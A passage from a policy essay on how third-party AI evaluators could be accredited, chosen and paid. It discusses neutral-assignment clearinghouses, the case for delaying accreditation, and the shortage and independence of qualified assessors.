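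These routes can be combined. An accredited laboratory could measure the protocol score, an inspection body could judge it together with the red-teaming results, and a third body could check the developer's claim. Paying three organisations would be hard to justify except for the most capable models.

### Change who chooses and pays

None of these standards prevents a developer from hiring the evaluator most likely to please it. Kalkar and colleagues note that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that did not get the top rating for a security from one agency could go to another. They propose that companies pay into a pooled fund whose administrator would select and pay evaluators.

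The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement in the United States. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to audits and use industry fees to support new firms. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so Congress should strengthen the agencies' oversight of private auditors.

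Neutral assignment would remove much of the pressure that Bak-Coleman describes, because a developer could no longer withhold the next contract. But the federation's fees are opt-in, so a developer that expected an unfavourable audit might stay out unless membership brought an advantage or a law required it. The clearinghouse would also have to write its minimum standards before anyone had settled what makes a capability test valid, though it could start with the checks that are possible now.

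### Hold off

Some people would rather have no accreditation than accreditation that gives false confidence. Accredited American crime laboratories have used unvalidated methods, which supports this view, and a developer could present an accredited report as proof of safety.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes how a badly designed assessment system can fail, though it does not argue for abandoning assessment. The system might overlook the most important mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. The center cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Kalkar and colleagues quote the center's warning about a "monoculture" of evaluators and developers' staff who share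 social circles and ideas about risk. Assigning evaluators neutrally would not solve that problem if all the candidates thought alike.

But delaying accreditation would not stop people from relying on evaluators. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and signatories of the White House Accord are already hiring auditors. Without accreditation, readers would have to trust an evaluator's claim that it kept its tuning tasks separate and read its transcripts. Assessors could instead start now and publish their full findings without granting accreditation. Readers could then see, for example, that an evaluator had kept good records but had never tested its ability to detect a hidden capability.

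### Finding people to do the assessing

Every proposal except waiting needs competent assessors. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with the staff of frontier developers. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls the field young, and other assurance professions took decades to build. An assessor without specialist knowledge might confirm that an evaluator had read its transcripts but miss that a scaffold was losing track of the task.

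Assessing AI evaluators may take fewer specialists than it seems. Counting logs, comparing bills, reading contracts and checking dates require an experienced assessor but not an expert in language models. If 25 evaluators each had one visit a year that took four days of a specialist's time, the total would be 100 days, or about half of one person's working year. Government AI institutes could lend specialists, as Canada's cybersecurity agency does for security laboratories.

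Structured guidance could make the rest of an assessor's work more consistent. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) requires an assessment method to cover both process and outcomes, give assessors clear instructions, and be supported by evidence that it is usable and effective. An accreditation body could meet the evidence requirement by sending two teams to the same evaluator and comparing their findings.

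Specialists' independence would be harder to arrange than their time. AISI developed Inspect, and its staff helped write the guidance on log analysis, so a specialist on loan from AISI could be judging an evaluator's decision to use AISI's tools. A specialist from industry might have worked for the developer whose model was tested. Accreditation bodies could pair specialists from different backgrounds and publish their competing interests, but with so few people available they would probably have to accept some conflicts of interest.
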